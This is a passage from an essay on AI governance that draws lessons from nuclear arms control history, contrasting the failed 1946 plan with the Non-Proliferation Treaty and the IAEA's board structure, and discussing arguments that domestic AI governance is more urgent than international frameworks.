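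Unfairness alone cannot explain why the plan failed and the treaty succeeded, because the treaty was unfair too. It let five countries keep their bombs and required all other members to go without. The Soviet Union could accept the treaty because it was one of the five. An AI agreement would likewise have to include China among the privileged countries, which would give the others grounds for complaint. The IAEA dealt with similar complaints partly by offering something in return. Wasil and colleagues note that it reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, fills the rest through elections that take geography into account, and helps its members use nuclear technology peacefully.

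Some papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* go further and argue that traditional arms control does not suit advanced AI at all. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, accept that nuclear history offers lessons, but think that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Nuclear history supports their view that domestic governance is more urgent. The United States asked the Soviet Union to trust an international authority in June 1946, before Congress had decided who should control the bomb in America.
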